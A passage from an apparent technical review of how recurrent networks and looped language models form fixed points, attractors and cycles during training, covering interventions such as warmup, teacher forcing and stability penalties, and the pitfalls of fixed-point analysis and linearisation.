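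One task, which Vecoven and colleagues had also used, was to recall the first number in a sequence of up to 600 random numbers. After 50 epochs, the average squared error was above 0.5 for networks with ordinary starting weights and below 0.001 for warmed-up networks. In another task, an agent learned from rewards to walk down a corridor and turn left or right at the end, according to a signal shown only at the start. With a corridor of 200 steps, the warmed-up networks found the best strategy sooner than the ordinary ones. The exception was an LSTM variant already set up for long memories, which warmup didn't suit.

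Warmup did not help when the networks had to recognise handwritten digits from pixels presented one at a time in a scrambled order, and the LSTM and GRU did worse with it. This makes the results on the other tasks more informative, because a procedure that simply produced better starting weights should have helped here too. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that the digit task depends more on varied activity on the way to an attractor than on the attractors themselves. They then warmed up only half of each layer, and these networks were among the best on all four of their supervised tasks.

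All these results are averages over three runs. The score counts two states as belonging to different attractors if they are more than 0.0001 apart after a fixed number of steps. It would therefore count states on a line of very slow points as separate attractors, and a network needs such a line to store a graded number. So the experiments support giving networks persistent states, but they don't show that the states have to be separate attractors. Warmup may also change the starting weights in other ways. Comparing warmed-up networks with others whose weights are equally large but produce only one attractor would help to show whether those changes explain the results.

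### Rescuing stuck networks

According to Dinc and colleagues, a network in a no-learning zone is stuck because its output is wrong and too confident for small changes in the weights to affect it. The ghost model therefore predicts that making the output less confident will restart learning.

In their rank-one networks, the output is σ(c(κ − 1)), where κ is the network's single internal variable and c is the confidence. The function σ is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1. Suppose a network is stuck at κ = −0.5 when the output should be 1. With c = 10, the output is 0.0000003. With c = 1, it is 0.18, and the gradient of the squared error with respect to κ is about 40,000 times larger than with c = 10.

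When Dinc and colleagues lowered the confidence of the 48 rank-one networks that had got stuck on the delay task, the gradients reappeared and the networks learned the task again. Letting training adjust c isn't a reliable alternative, because the gradient with respect to c vanishes along with the rest, and one network with a trainable c still got stuck.

They repeated the test on networks with no limit on their rank, which had to remember one of two cues. Training could adjust the confidence for the first 10,000 epochs. It then continued with the confidence either still adjustable or fixed at a lower value. The output formula divides by the total size of the readout weights, so a network couldn't restore its confidence by enlarging them. Accuracy rose further with the lower value, sometimes to 100 per cent, but values that were too low prevented lasting improvement.

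This is a fairly clean test of why the networks were stuck, because the intervention changes a single number after the failure has occurred, and the second experiment has a matching control. But it tests only the explanation for the failure, since a network could recover this way whether or not its original improvement came from a ghost.

The other remedy, more trainable ranks, is harder to interpret and follows less directly from the ghost model, which has only one variable. Dinc and colleagues trained networks of 100 units with nine different ranks, from 1 to 100. Networks with higher ranks needed fewer epochs. At a high learning rate, only a few networks learned without getting stuck, all with a rank of at least 10. Rank one is enough for the task, so the extra ranks may have helped by giving gradient descent more ways around the bad regions.

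But the starting weights changed too. Each recurrent weight is a sum of K random products, where K is the rank, so its typical size grows with the square root of K. By the formulas Dinc and colleagues used, a typical starting weight is 0.01 at rank one and 0.1 at rank 100. They acknowledge that differences in initialisation may explain some of the gain in speed. The comparison in which the tolerable learning rate rose almost a hundredfold also changed the output confidence along with the rank, because the rank-one networks had a fixed confidence of 10, while the full-rank networks had a trainable readout that started with small weights. A better test would start every network from the same weight matrix and vary only the number of directions that training can change.

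### Steering round a bifurcation

If certain bifurcations cause jumps in the loss, a training method that avoids them should make the loss fall smoothly. Eisenmann and colleagues studied one such method, *generalised teacher forcing*, which was then new. During training, it replaces the network's state at each step with a mixture:

(1 − α) × the network's own state + α × a state inferred from the data.

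This keeps the network near the right trajectory and multiplies the effect of any earlier disturbance by 1 − α at every step. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that a large enough α rules out the degenerate transcritical bifurcation, in which a stable state goes off to infinity. Let r be the sum of the norms of the network's two recurrent weight matrices, which limits how much one step can stretch a displacement. If r is above 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 is enough. For r = 1.25, that range is 0.2 to 1.

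For example, if a unit multiplies its state by 1 and then adds 1, the state grows without limit when the unit runs alone. If α = 0.1 and the state inferred from the data is 10, the mixture settles at 19. The derivative of this value with respect to the multiplier is 171, so the gradient is large but no longer infinite. The method removes the bifurcation from the training calculation, but the network may still behave badly without forcing.

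The experimental evidence is one pair of runs in which Eisenmann and colleagues trained a ten-unit network to reproduce a cycle. Without forcing, the loss jumped sharply several times at bifurcations. With forcing at α = 0.1, it fell smoothly and reached a much lower value. The run without forcing is a stronger control because it used gradient clipping, and limiting the size of each update wasn't enough to prevent the jumps in that run.

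Besides removing bifurcations, forcing gives the network information about the correct state at every step and weakens gradients from the distant past. With α = 0.1, it multiplies a gradient that travels back 50 steps by 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Either effect could make training smoother, even in a network that never comes near a bifurcation. The theorem also covers only one type of bifurcation, so there is less evidence that forcing tends to avoid bifurcations altogether.

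### Smaller steps in sensitive directions

Near a bifurcation, one or two directions can dominate learning, so gradient descent's steps along them might cause the trouble. Suppose the loss is ½(100a² + b²) and the learning rate is 0.03. Each update multiplies a by −2, so a diverges, while b shrinks by only 3 per cent. A *natural-gradient* method divides each step by a measure of how sensitive the network is to changes in that direction. If it divides the step in a by 100, both a and b shrink by 3 per cent per update.

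Correcting every direction in a recurrent network usually takes too much computation. If only a few directions cause the large swings in the loss, correcting those few should be enough. Hazelden and Shea-Brown tested this on their task with two fixed points and an orbit. They compared ordinary gradient descent with versions that corrected only the one or three most sensitive directions. Correcting one direction didn't remove the swings, but correcting three made the loss fall smoothly throughout.

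Hazelden and Shea-Brown did not match one of the three directions to the fixed points and the other two to the orbit, and they describe the result as supportive. Correcting along three arbitrary directions, or lowering the learning rate overall, would show whether the choice of directions matters. It would also be useful to know whether the corrected network went through the same bifurcations. If it did, the bifurcations alone could not explain the swings, because they would have occurred without the swings.

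### Helping learning and being necessary for it

The interventions differ in how much they alter besides their target:

| Change to training | Intended target | What else it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal consistency penalty | Slow states | The loss, which now gives feedback at every step |
| Hand-built memory or warmup | Slow states or attractors at the start | Possibly other properties of the starting weights |
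| Lower output confidence | Flat regions of the loss | The size of the gradient outside those regions too |
| More trainable ranks | Routes round the flat regions | Capacity and the size of the starting weights |
| Generalised teacher forcing | One type of bifurcation | The states used in training and the reach of the gradient |
| Low-rank natural gradient | The most sensitive directions | The step size along them |

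Lowering the output confidence comes closest to changing only the proposed cause. The experiments on slow states isolate their proposed cause less well, but they test it in more ways. A penalty, a hand-built memory and warmup all made long memories easier to learn. Since each has different side effects, it is unlikely that all three worked only through those side effects.

None of this shows that ordinary training has to form slow states before it can succeed. To test that, researchers would have to prevent slow states from forming and see whether learning fails. Ribeiro and colleagues came close to this test with their stable LSTM, which failed on sequences of 200 symbols. But their constraint also applied to the finished network, so the failure might mean that a stable LSTM can't hold the memory at all, however it is trained. Their orthogonal network learned the same task without bifurcations,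 and Qian and Pehlevan's alternative networks performed the flip-flop task without stable fixed points, so neither bifurcations nor stable fixed points are necessary in general.

Temporary structures allow a fairer test because researchers can block them without removing part of the final solution. One candidate is the spike at epoch 800 in the delayed-addition network that didn't improve until about epoch 2,500. Researchers could restart that network many times from a checkpoint just before the spike, with smaller updates or different training examples, until some runs avoided it. If those runs learned just as soon, the spike wasn't necessary. If they stayed on the plateau while the others left it, that would be much better evidence that the spike helped the network learn than the fact that it came before the improvement.

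## Language models that loop over their own layers

The networks in these experiments were small, and most learned artificial tasks. Looped language models let researchers ask some of the same questions about networks with billions of weights. An ordinary language model is a transformer that passes each token (a word or part of a word) once through a stack of different layers. A looped language model passes it through the same block of layers several times before producing the next token. Extra loops add computation without adding weights, and developers hope this will improve reasoning.

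### Recurrent in depth

The usual design has three parts. A *prelude* of ordinary layers turns the text into an internal state, a recurrent block updates this state repeatedly, and a *coda* turns the final state into a prediction. If e is the output of the prelude, each loop computes

h(t+1) = Φ(h(t), e)

where t counts loops and h contains the vectors for all the tokens in the text so far.

The rule looks like that of any recurrent network, except that the input e stays the same from loop to loop. A looped model's fixed points therefore stay in place, so its state may reach them, whereas the fixed points of a network that reads a sequence keep moving as the input changes.

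A transformer can also be recurrent in the older sense, by carrying state from one token to the next. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) passes a high-level state this way, without extra loops through the layers.

Some looped models receive the input e only at the start. According to *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026), if such a loop settles at a stable fixed point, the influence of its starting state fades exponentially. For example, a loop that halves its state each time keeps only 0.1 per cent of the input after ten loops. If it also adds e each time, which is called *input injection*, it settles at 2e and keeps the input indefinitely. Without input injection, a stable loop can retain information about its input only by settling in different basins for different inputs.

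### A steady cycle through the layers

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four trained models on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. They ran each model for 128 loops, far more than in training, and measured how far the state after each layer was from its value in the last loop.

| Model | Parameters | Layers before, in and after the loop | Typical loops in training | Input injection | Settles? |
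|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | No |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae | 0.77 billion | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

In the three models that settle, the state still changes from layer to layer, but each layer produces the same state in every loop. Suppose a block has two layers. The first halves the state and adds 3, and the second halves it again. Starting from 0, the states are 3, 1.5, 3.75, 1.88, 3.94, 1.97 and so on. The state after the first layer approaches 4 and the state after the second approaches 2, so the state settles into a cycle between 4 and 2. Checking it only once per loop would show a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues call this pattern a *cyclic fixed point* and prove that if the whole block has a fixed point, every layer in it has one too. It differs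 from the limit cycles in earlier sections, where one unchanging rule kept the state moving.

As the states settle, the attention patterns settle too. Blayney and colleagues prove that a layer's attention changes between loops by at most a constant times the change in its input.

The states of a few tokens instead keep orbiting or drifting, as Huginn's developers had noticed. Blayney and colleagues found this behaviour in about 0.02 per cent of tokens on GSM8K, or 0.14 per cent with a long prompt that gave the model a persona. They chose the detection thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them, but the behaviour was rare at every setting they tried.

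Looped models can converge without training. In randomly initialised 12-layer models, input injection produced stable fixed points with most placements of the normalisation layers, which rescale the activity. Every version was unstable without injection, and Ouro's placement was unstable even with it. So the architecture can explain much of the difference between Ouro and the other models.

### The stages of an ordinary transformer, repeated

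In ordinary transformers, some layers tend to mix information between tokens, the middle layers to produce the most useful general representations, and the last layers to refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues measured mixing by how evenly attention spreads over earlier tokens, and found that looped models repeat a pattern of mixing in each loop.

Ouro's pattern resembles that of the ordinary Llama models, although its developers trained it from scratch as a looped model. Parcae's resembles that of a similar model trained with only one pass through the block. In the retrofitted models, which started as ordinary language models, the prelude and coda carry out the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones. Blayney and colleagues know of no ordinary model with a pattern like Huginn's. They attribute this to Huginn's repeated normalisation, which suppresses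 the very large activations that usually drive these stages.

The loops also do more than repeat themselves. A simple classifier trained on Huginn's states answered science questions much better as the number of loops rose to about ten, then stopped improving. In Ouro, which has no coda, the early layers of each later loop move the state away from a prediction, and the late layers bring it back.

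### Isolating stability

Running more loops than were used in training harms Ouro's performance, while Huginn's stays the same or improves. Stability could explain this difference, but the two models differ in many other ways. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which a single number, ρ, sets how much of the old state each loop carries forward directly. In training, the number of loops varied around a mean of eight and never exceeded 16.

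In a one-variable version where each loop multiplies the state by ρ and adds 1, the state settles at 1.33 when ρ = 0.25. When ρ = 1, the state grows by 1 with every loop, so it reaches 128 after 128 loops from a start of 0. The real models also have a nonlinear part, but they behaved similarly. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted, and the prediction error rose once the number of loops exceeded the training range. With ρ = 0.25, all three stayed steady.

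This is much better evidence than the comparison of Ouro with Huginn. But changing ρ has a side effect, because ρ controls how long the state retains information from earlier loops as well as whether it is stable. The benefit of stability is only that extra loops do no harm, since the stable models didn't keep improving. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether stability helps or restricts reasoning.

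### Training for a fixed point

In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (May 2026), Yang, Han and colleagues tried to train looped models to be stable. They first trained a single transformer layer, looped four times, on 100,000 four-digit additions.

The placement of the normalisation determined how the model failed when it ran for longer. When normalisation was inside the layer's update, the model stayed accurate for a few extra loops, but its state grew until the answers were wrong. Normalising the whole state kept it bounded and let it approach an attractor, but that attractor gave wrong answers. A penalty on the difference between successive states, much like the temporal consistency penalty of Haputhanthri and colleagues, had little effect on either problem.

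Their method, STARS, penalises the *spectral radius* of the Jacobian, the absolute value of its largest eigenvalue, which has to be below 1 at a stable fixed point. Calculating the radius exactly would take too long, so they estimate it in three steps:

1. Multiply a random vector by the Jacobian.
2. Rescale the result to length 1.
3. Multiply it by the Jacobian again and measure its length.

For a diagonal Jacobian with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.3 and a starting vector of (1, 1), the estimate is 0.86. STARS also randomly varies the number of loops so that the penalty applies to states from many points along the trajectory.

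On addition, the model reached a stable fixed point and answered every problem correctly however many loops it ran. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Ouro on 400,000 maths problems and tested it on five benchmarks:

| Average accuracy | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

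STARS halves the loss of accuracy between four and eight loops, but doesn't prevent it. The model therefore hadn't reached a fixed point by the fourth loop, since the next four changed its answers. This makes the language model weaker evidence for training toward a fixed point than the addition model. In the language model, random loop counts and the stability penalty each slowed the decline, so the penalty accounts for only part of the improvement.

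### Does oscillation do any work?

Some loops approach a fixed point by swinging from one side of it to the other. In October 2026, Park and Rusch asked in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* whether this motion is useful. They studied looped puzzle solvers with 7 to 27 million parameters, which are not language models.

Near a fixed point, one slow oscillation can delay everything connected to it. Suppose u is the oscillating part of the state and e is the rest:

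u(t+1) = −0.95 u(t)

e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t) + 0.1 u(t).

If e starts at 1 and u at 0, e falls below 0.001 in ten steps. If both start at 1, e takes 83 steps to fall below 0.001 and stay there, because it eventually decays as slowly as u. Park and Rusch prove that this happens generally when the oscillation decays more slowly than the rest.

They tested the explanation on two trained solvers, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Once a solver was close to a correct solution, they removed the oscillating part of its state once and then let it run normally. It settled sooner, by about as much as the linear equations predicted. FPRM gave the same answer as before, so the oscillation had only delayed settling in this case.

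FPRM solved fewer puzzles when Park and Rusch repeatedly suppressed an alternating part of its motion before its answer had stabilised. This suggests that the same kind of motion can support the computation early and slow it down later. However, they intervened repeatedly in the early case and only once in the late case, so timing alone may not explain the different effects.

Their own model, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), avoids the need to choose which oscillations to remove. It represents each token with complex numbers, and rotating all the numbers for one token by the same angle never changes the output. The model counts as settled when nothing except these angles is changing.

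On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of difficult Sudoku puzzles, QRR solved 97.9 per cent, compared with 91.5 per cent for the published FPRM. It stopped after a median of 27 steps, while FPRM took 122. But QRR was slightly less accurate than FPRM on one set of mazes, and on another it needed 42 steps, compared with 36 for FPRM. Some oscillations in QRR still affect its output, so its success doesn't show that oscillation is useless.

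### What convergence means

Researchers disagree about what it means for a loop to reach a fixed point. Yang and colleagues treat it as the completion of reasoning. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) take a related view, that a looped model is an unfinished attempt to compute an equilibrium. They prove that if each loop shrinks distances by a factor L, the distance to the equilibrium after T loops is at most L^T times the starting distance. With L = 0.5, at most 6.25 per cent of the starting distance remains after four loops. The proof assumes that the loop shrinks distances and starts near enough to the equilibrium, but Ouro's continual drift shows that a trained loop needn't behave this way.

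In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (September 2026), Huang, Shi and colleagues say it is contested whether looped models should learn fixed points. They favour fixed points on practical grounds, because the final state can then replace the whole path that led to it, which saves memory and computation.

Stored attention data can be used to test whether a looped model's states converge. A transformer stores data called *keys and values* for every earlier token as it writes, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for each loop. If the states have settled, the last set should work for every loop. Using only the last set barely affects Huginn on GSM8K, but Ouro's accuracy falls sharply. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model that Huang, Shi and colleagues trained at a fixed number of loops, accuracy fell from 50.6 to 21.2 per cent.

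They also found that the training method can determine whether a model converges. They trained models with Huginn's design at five loops and then ran them for 64. *Perplexity*, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25 per cent in models trained with gradients sent back through all five loops, but by at most 2 per cent when gradients went through only the last two. Yet training at a single depth gives the best predictions at that depth, even though it makes the model less tolerant of sharing keys and values, so a model can predict well without converging.

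Some developers don't rely on convergence. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a looped model with 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active for any token. The model always applies each layer twice before moving to the next, so its results don't depend on what further applications would produce. The paper reports that it outperforms an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model that takes about the same time to train.

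A model can converge without having finished reasoning. Even randomly initialised models, which haven't learned to reason, can converge. The addition model with normalisation on the whole state converged to wrong answers. FPRM stops when its state has almost stopped changing, yet 8.9 per cent of its final Sudoku answers were wrong. QRR was wrong on only 0.1 per cent of the puzzles on which it stopped, so convergence can be a good sign of a correct answer in a particular trained model, but this has to be checked for each model.

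A loop can also be useful without converging. Suppose the task is to find the node eight steps ahead on a circle of numbered nodes. A rule that moves one node forward per loop has no fixed point, but it reaches the answer after eight loops and moves past it on the ninth.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a task of this kind, with 16 nodes whose connections appeared in shuffled order. In a model that looped four layers eight times, they could read the intermediate nodes from the state one after another, a few layers apart. To check whether the model used them, they replaced part of its state between loops with the state from a run that started from a different node. This affected the answer, which showed that the model relied on these intermediate states.

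But a shared block doesn't always take equal steps. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) compares models that learned an eight-step walk using eight loops with models that used six. Both can reach the right node, but the six-loop models have to fit more than one step into some loops, and their progress is irregular. Sesodia and colleagues point out that ordinary text has no known intermediate answers to compare with a model's states. This makes it much harder to tell what a looped language model is doing on the way to its fixed point.

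### Equal accuracy, different dynamics

Looped transformers can also perform equally well with different internal dynamics, another case of solution degeneracy. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained tiny looped networks with 16-dimensional states to decide whether a piece of evidence was positive or negative. In some trials the evidence disappeared partway through, so the network had to hold its decision.

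Ten networks that differed only in their starting weights all reached perfect accuracy. Kim then increased the evidence against a decision the network was already holding, and tracked what happened to that decision's fixed point:

| Networks | What happened to the fixed point |
|---|---|
| 5 | It merged with a saddle and both vanished |
| 1 | It became unstable, and the state began to circle around it |
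| 1 | It survived throughout the range tested |
| 3 | The network had only one stable state |

The differences affect how many loops a decision takes. In the first group, evidence just strong enough to remove the fixed point leaves a ghost. Evidence four times closer to the threshold takes twice as many loops, as in the model of Dinc and colleagues. If problems are spread evenly above the threshold, the share still unsolved after N loops falls as 1/N². For one limit on the number of loops, this predicts that 1 per cent will be unsolved, and Kim measured 0.7 to 1.1 per cent.

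The law didn't hold for the network whose state circled. Its fixed point became unstable when the evidence reached 0.0386, but the state didn't escape until the evidence was about 29 per cent stronger. So you can't tell from accuracy alone how a network will use extra loops. Kim proposes looking for the 1/N² pattern in larger looped models, where it is still a prediction.

### Almost no evidence from training checkpoints

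Very few studies have followed these dynamics while a looped language model learns. The main exception, *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025), compared checkpoints of a transformer with several separate loops of one or two layers each. Within a loop, the changes to the state became small after about five to ten repetitions. At later checkpoints, the changes shrank faster, and the angle between successive changes was steadier, at roughly 50 to 60 degrees.

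This shows that the movement within each loop became more regular during training, but not that fixed points formed, because shrinking steps don't guarantee convergence. For example, steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, all in the same direction, shrink toward zero but carry the state arbitrarily far. The reported measurements also don't connect a change in the dynamics with a sudden gain in performance.

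Other checkpoint evidence comes from much simpler models. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) includes snapshots of a one-layer transformer after 100, 300 and 2,000 training steps on a synthetic task of finding the main direction of variation in data. Among Kim's tiny networks, eight of ten had reached their final type of dynamics by step 250, although their losses later fell by a further factor of 4 to 24. We can't infer from either result when a language model's dynamics take shape.

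It is therefore unknown whether the cyclic fixed points in the large models that Blayney and colleagues studied appear suddenly, develop gradually or exist from the start. Their results from randomly initialised models make the last possibility plausible for models with input injection. Finding out would require repeating the measurements on training checkpoints of a large looped model.

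## What makes the analysis hard to interpret

Analysing the checkpoints of a large looped model would take a lot of computation, and the results would be hard to interpret, as they already are for much smaller networks. Even with every weight of a trained network and a working search program, the number of fixed points the program finds can depend on its settings. The fixed points can also give a misleading picture of how the network handles real inputs.

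### Fixed points and slow points

A search that minimises q almost never reaches exactly zero, so researchers have to decide how small q must be for a state to count as fixed. Their choices differ widely. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) accepts any state with q below 10⁻⁸, while *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* requires q below 10⁻¹⁰. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022) requires a speed below 10⁻⁶, or a q of about 10⁻¹². Speed is roughly the square root of q, so states that pass these tests can still move at about 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per step, which at a constant speed would take them 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in 1,000 steps.

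The cutoff matters most in the directions where a network keeps its memory. If a state moves at speed s along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the linear approximation puts the true fixed point s/(1 − λ) away. For s = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.5, that distance is 0.0002, so the state is practically at the fixed point. For λ = 0.999, the distance is 0.1, and the update rule could easily curve enough over that distance that no fixed point exists.

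On a line attractor, the number of fixed points a search program finds depends mostly on the program's settings, so we can learn little about the network from it. These programs usually merge points that lie close together. BrainPy's *High-dimensional Analyzers*, a guide to one of them, describes a filter for points that are too similar to one another. On a line of length 2, merging points less than 0.1 apart leaves about 20 of them, while merging points less than 0.01 apart leaves about 200.

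*Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) ranks about 1,000 candidate points by speed and keeps the 100 slowest for eigenvalue analysis, instead of using a speed cutoff. This is a reasonable way to compare how slow different networks are, but it would return 100 points even from a network with a single fixed point.

The number of fixed points often doesn't matter. In tasks like delayed addition, researchers need only compare a network's drift over a trial with the error that the task allows. When the number does matter, they can report it at several tolerances. renn, a software library for analysing recurrent networks, returns a set of points for each tolerance. A count that stays the same from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² is probably a property of the network. If it keeps changing, the network may have a continuous region of slow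 points.

### Inputs that keep changing

Most searches for fixed points hold the input constant, often at zero. For example, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) starts its search from 10,000 states that its networks reached while processing reviews. The networks received a new word at every step of a review, but the search sets the input to zero.

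The one-unit network with w = 1.5 shows how misleading a constant input can be:

| Input | What the unit does |
|---|---|
| 0 at every step | Settles at +0.86 or −0.86, depending on where it starts |
| +1 at every step | Settles at +0.99 from any start |
| +1 and −1 in turn | Alternates between 0.91 and 0.35, or between −0.35 and −0.91, depending on where it starts |
| +2 at every step | Settles at +1.00 from any start |
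| +2 and −2 in turn | Alternates between +0.72 and −0.72 from any start |

When the input alternates between +1 and −1, the unit remembers the sign of its starting state. Someone who analyzed the unit with the input held at either value would find only one attractor and wrongly conclude that the unit can't remember. When the input alternates between +2 and −2, the unit forgets where it started, even though it has two attractors at zero input.

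When the input repeats, researchers can treat one full cycle as a single step and search for fixed points of the combined rule. When the input is irregular, they can start two copies of the network in different states, give both the same recorded inputs, and see whether the copies converge. If they do, the difference between the starting states has no lasting effect, even if the network's fixed points at zero input suggest that it would. This test shows whether the analysis at constant input applies, but not how the network stores information. The problem is smaller in tasks like those of Driscoll and colleagues, where the input stays constant within each phase, apart from noise.

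### Where linearisation fails

In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem as the justification for linearising around a fixed point. The theorem states that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near any *hyperbolic* fixed point. In discrete time, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the Jacobian has an absolute value of 1.

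A true line attractor violates this condition at every point. A state moved along the line stays where it is, so the eigenvalue in that direction is exactly 1. The theorem then gives no guarantee, and the linear approximation can be wrong about stability. For example, the update rules h − h³ and h + h³ both have a fixed point at 0 with a slope of 1, so the linear approximation predicts that a state of 0.1 will stay at 0.1. The state actually shrinks to about 0.02 after 1,000 steps under the first rule and grows past 1 in fewer than 60 steps under the second.

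In trained networks the eigenvalue is usually close to 1 but not exactly 1, so the theorem applies, but possibly only in a tiny region. Suppose a displacement x along the line changes by −0.001x + 0.1x² at each step. With the linear term alone, the eigenvalue is 0.999 and the state slowly returns to the fixed point. But the two terms cancel at x = 0.01, and any larger displacement grows.

Other mathematical results apply when the state returns to a line much faster than it drifts along the line. Under suitable conditions, a small change in the weights then shifts the line slightly without destroying it, although the points on the line may no longer be fixed. The sentiment LSTM meets the requirement of a much faster return only loosely, since its memory lasts about ten times as long along the line as in the next-slowest directions.

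Another problem is choosing which fixed point to linearise around. The usual choice is the nearest one, but the resulting approximation can be inaccurate. With w = 1.5 and a state of 0.40, the nearest fixed point is the unstable one at 0. Linearising there gives a next state of 0.60, and linearising around the attractor at 0.86 gives 0.68, while the true next state is 0.54. When Smith and colleagues used the standard method, such errors built up over many steps until the linearised trajectory diverged from the real one, so they had to restart from the network's true state at every step.

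Smith and colleagues say that non-hyperbolic fixed points haven't seemed to pose a major problem in practice. Their view is fair for explanations that passed further tests, such as the effects of individual words in the sentiment networks. Researchers should still check that a linear approximation holds over the whole time the explanation covers.

### The largest activity may not drive the output

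A network of 100 units has a 100-dimensional state, so researchers usually plot its *principal components*, the directions along which its activity varies most. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2024) shows that these directions may contribute very little to the network's output, though researchers can easily assume that they produce it.

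If w is the vector of output weights and x the state, the output is

z = ρ |w| |x|

where ρ is the correlation between the two, or the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the output has to be 1 and |x| is 10. With |w| = 0.2, ρ must be 0.5, so much of the activity has to point along the output weights. With |w| = 10, ρ must be only 0.01, and the output can come from a small part of the activity. Schuessler and colleagues call these two cases *aligned* and *oblique* dynamics. In principle, a network with large output weights could also reduce its activity, but they show that this makes a recurrent network unstable.

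In one experiment, networks learned to produce an output that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a cue. In a network with small output weights, the two largest components of its activity were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). In a network with large output weights, the two largest components almost completely failed to reconstruct it (R² = 0.005), and eight were needed to get above 0.9. Yet the activity of the two networks had nearly the same number of dimensions, since four components accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the first network and five in the second.

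Plotting only the two largest components of the second network's state would have suggested the wrong mechanism. In those components, the state rotated in the same direction for both cues, although the outputs rotated in opposite directions. The opposite rotations appeared only in much smaller components.

The size of the initial output weights had the same effect on alignment in all five tasks that Schuessler and colleagues tried. They point out that standard software starts with large output weights, which lead to oblique dynamics, or to unstable solutions if training includes no noise. This adds to solution degeneracy, because oblique networks differed more from one another than aligned ones did. The difference was largest in the rotation task and smallest in the flip-flop, which may be one reason the flip-flop has produced such consistent results.

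The largest components also matter. When Schuessler and colleagues briefly pushed the state of an oblique network along its largest components, the rotation stayed shifted. An equally large push along the output weights changed the output much more at first but had little lasting effect. The large components therefore help keep the rotation going, while smaller ones carry it to the output. A better analysis would also plot the output directions, check how many components are needed to reconstruct the output, and test the proposed mechanism with pushes in both kinds of direction. The sentiment study partly meets this standard because its line attractor runs in the same direction as the readout.

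Recordings from monkeys suggest that this problem can also arise in the brain. During a cycling task, the correlation between motor cortex activity and the weights that best reconstructed the hand's velocity was only 0.04 to 0.07. It was 0.17 to 0.23 when monkeys controlled a cursor with their brain activity. A higher correlation is expected in cursor experiments because researchers usually choose output weights that lie within the largest components of the activity.

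### Giving a phase portrait a meaning

A *phase portrait* is a picture of a system's fixed points, cycles and trajectories. Even an accurate one doesn't explain what the network computes. *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (Katz and Reggia, 2016) lists several things a fixed point can represent, including a stored memory, the solution to an optimisation problem and a waypoint on a longer path. The Jacobian can't be used to tell which of these a given fixed point represents.

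The unit with attractors at ±0.86 could be storing the last pulse, a decision, or whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of ones. Telling these apart requires knowing which inputs move the state between the attractors and what the readout outputs at each one. Finite automata make this easier for tasks with discrete symbols, but someone still has to recognise that the two-state automaton computes parity.

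Exact equations don't remove the need for this work either. *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, includes one with ten parameters that takes two numbers as input and makes about one error in 13,000. Its output is a piecewise-linear function, so one can draw every region and write down its formula. Even with these formulas, the accompanying analysis needs further reasoning to explain why the model is accurate. Many of the models in the collection have no such explanation, although all have fewer than 1,500 parameters.

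Chaotic networks are also hard to interpret because we can understand the rule they follow and still be unable to predict what they will do. The Lorenz system, a model of convection, has only three equations, but its long-term behaviour is unpredictable because tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Munigety (2026) makes this point in *Between Amnesia and Chaos* about a network of 20 simulated oscillators with trainable springs and damping. All the network's variables have a physical meaning, but with the weakest damping, small differences in its state grew exponentially at a rate of 0.23 per unit of time. At that rate, an error of one in a million reaches 1 after about 60 time units, and measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only about 30 time units.

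Munigety concludes that we can plot the dynamics of a chaotic network without learning why a particular input leads to a particular output. This is a small study by an independent researcher, but the argument doesn't depend on the details of the experiment. A phase portrait can still explain the network's typical behaviour, such as which regions it visits and how often, but it can't give a usable explanation of each individual output.

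### Following fixed points between checkpoints

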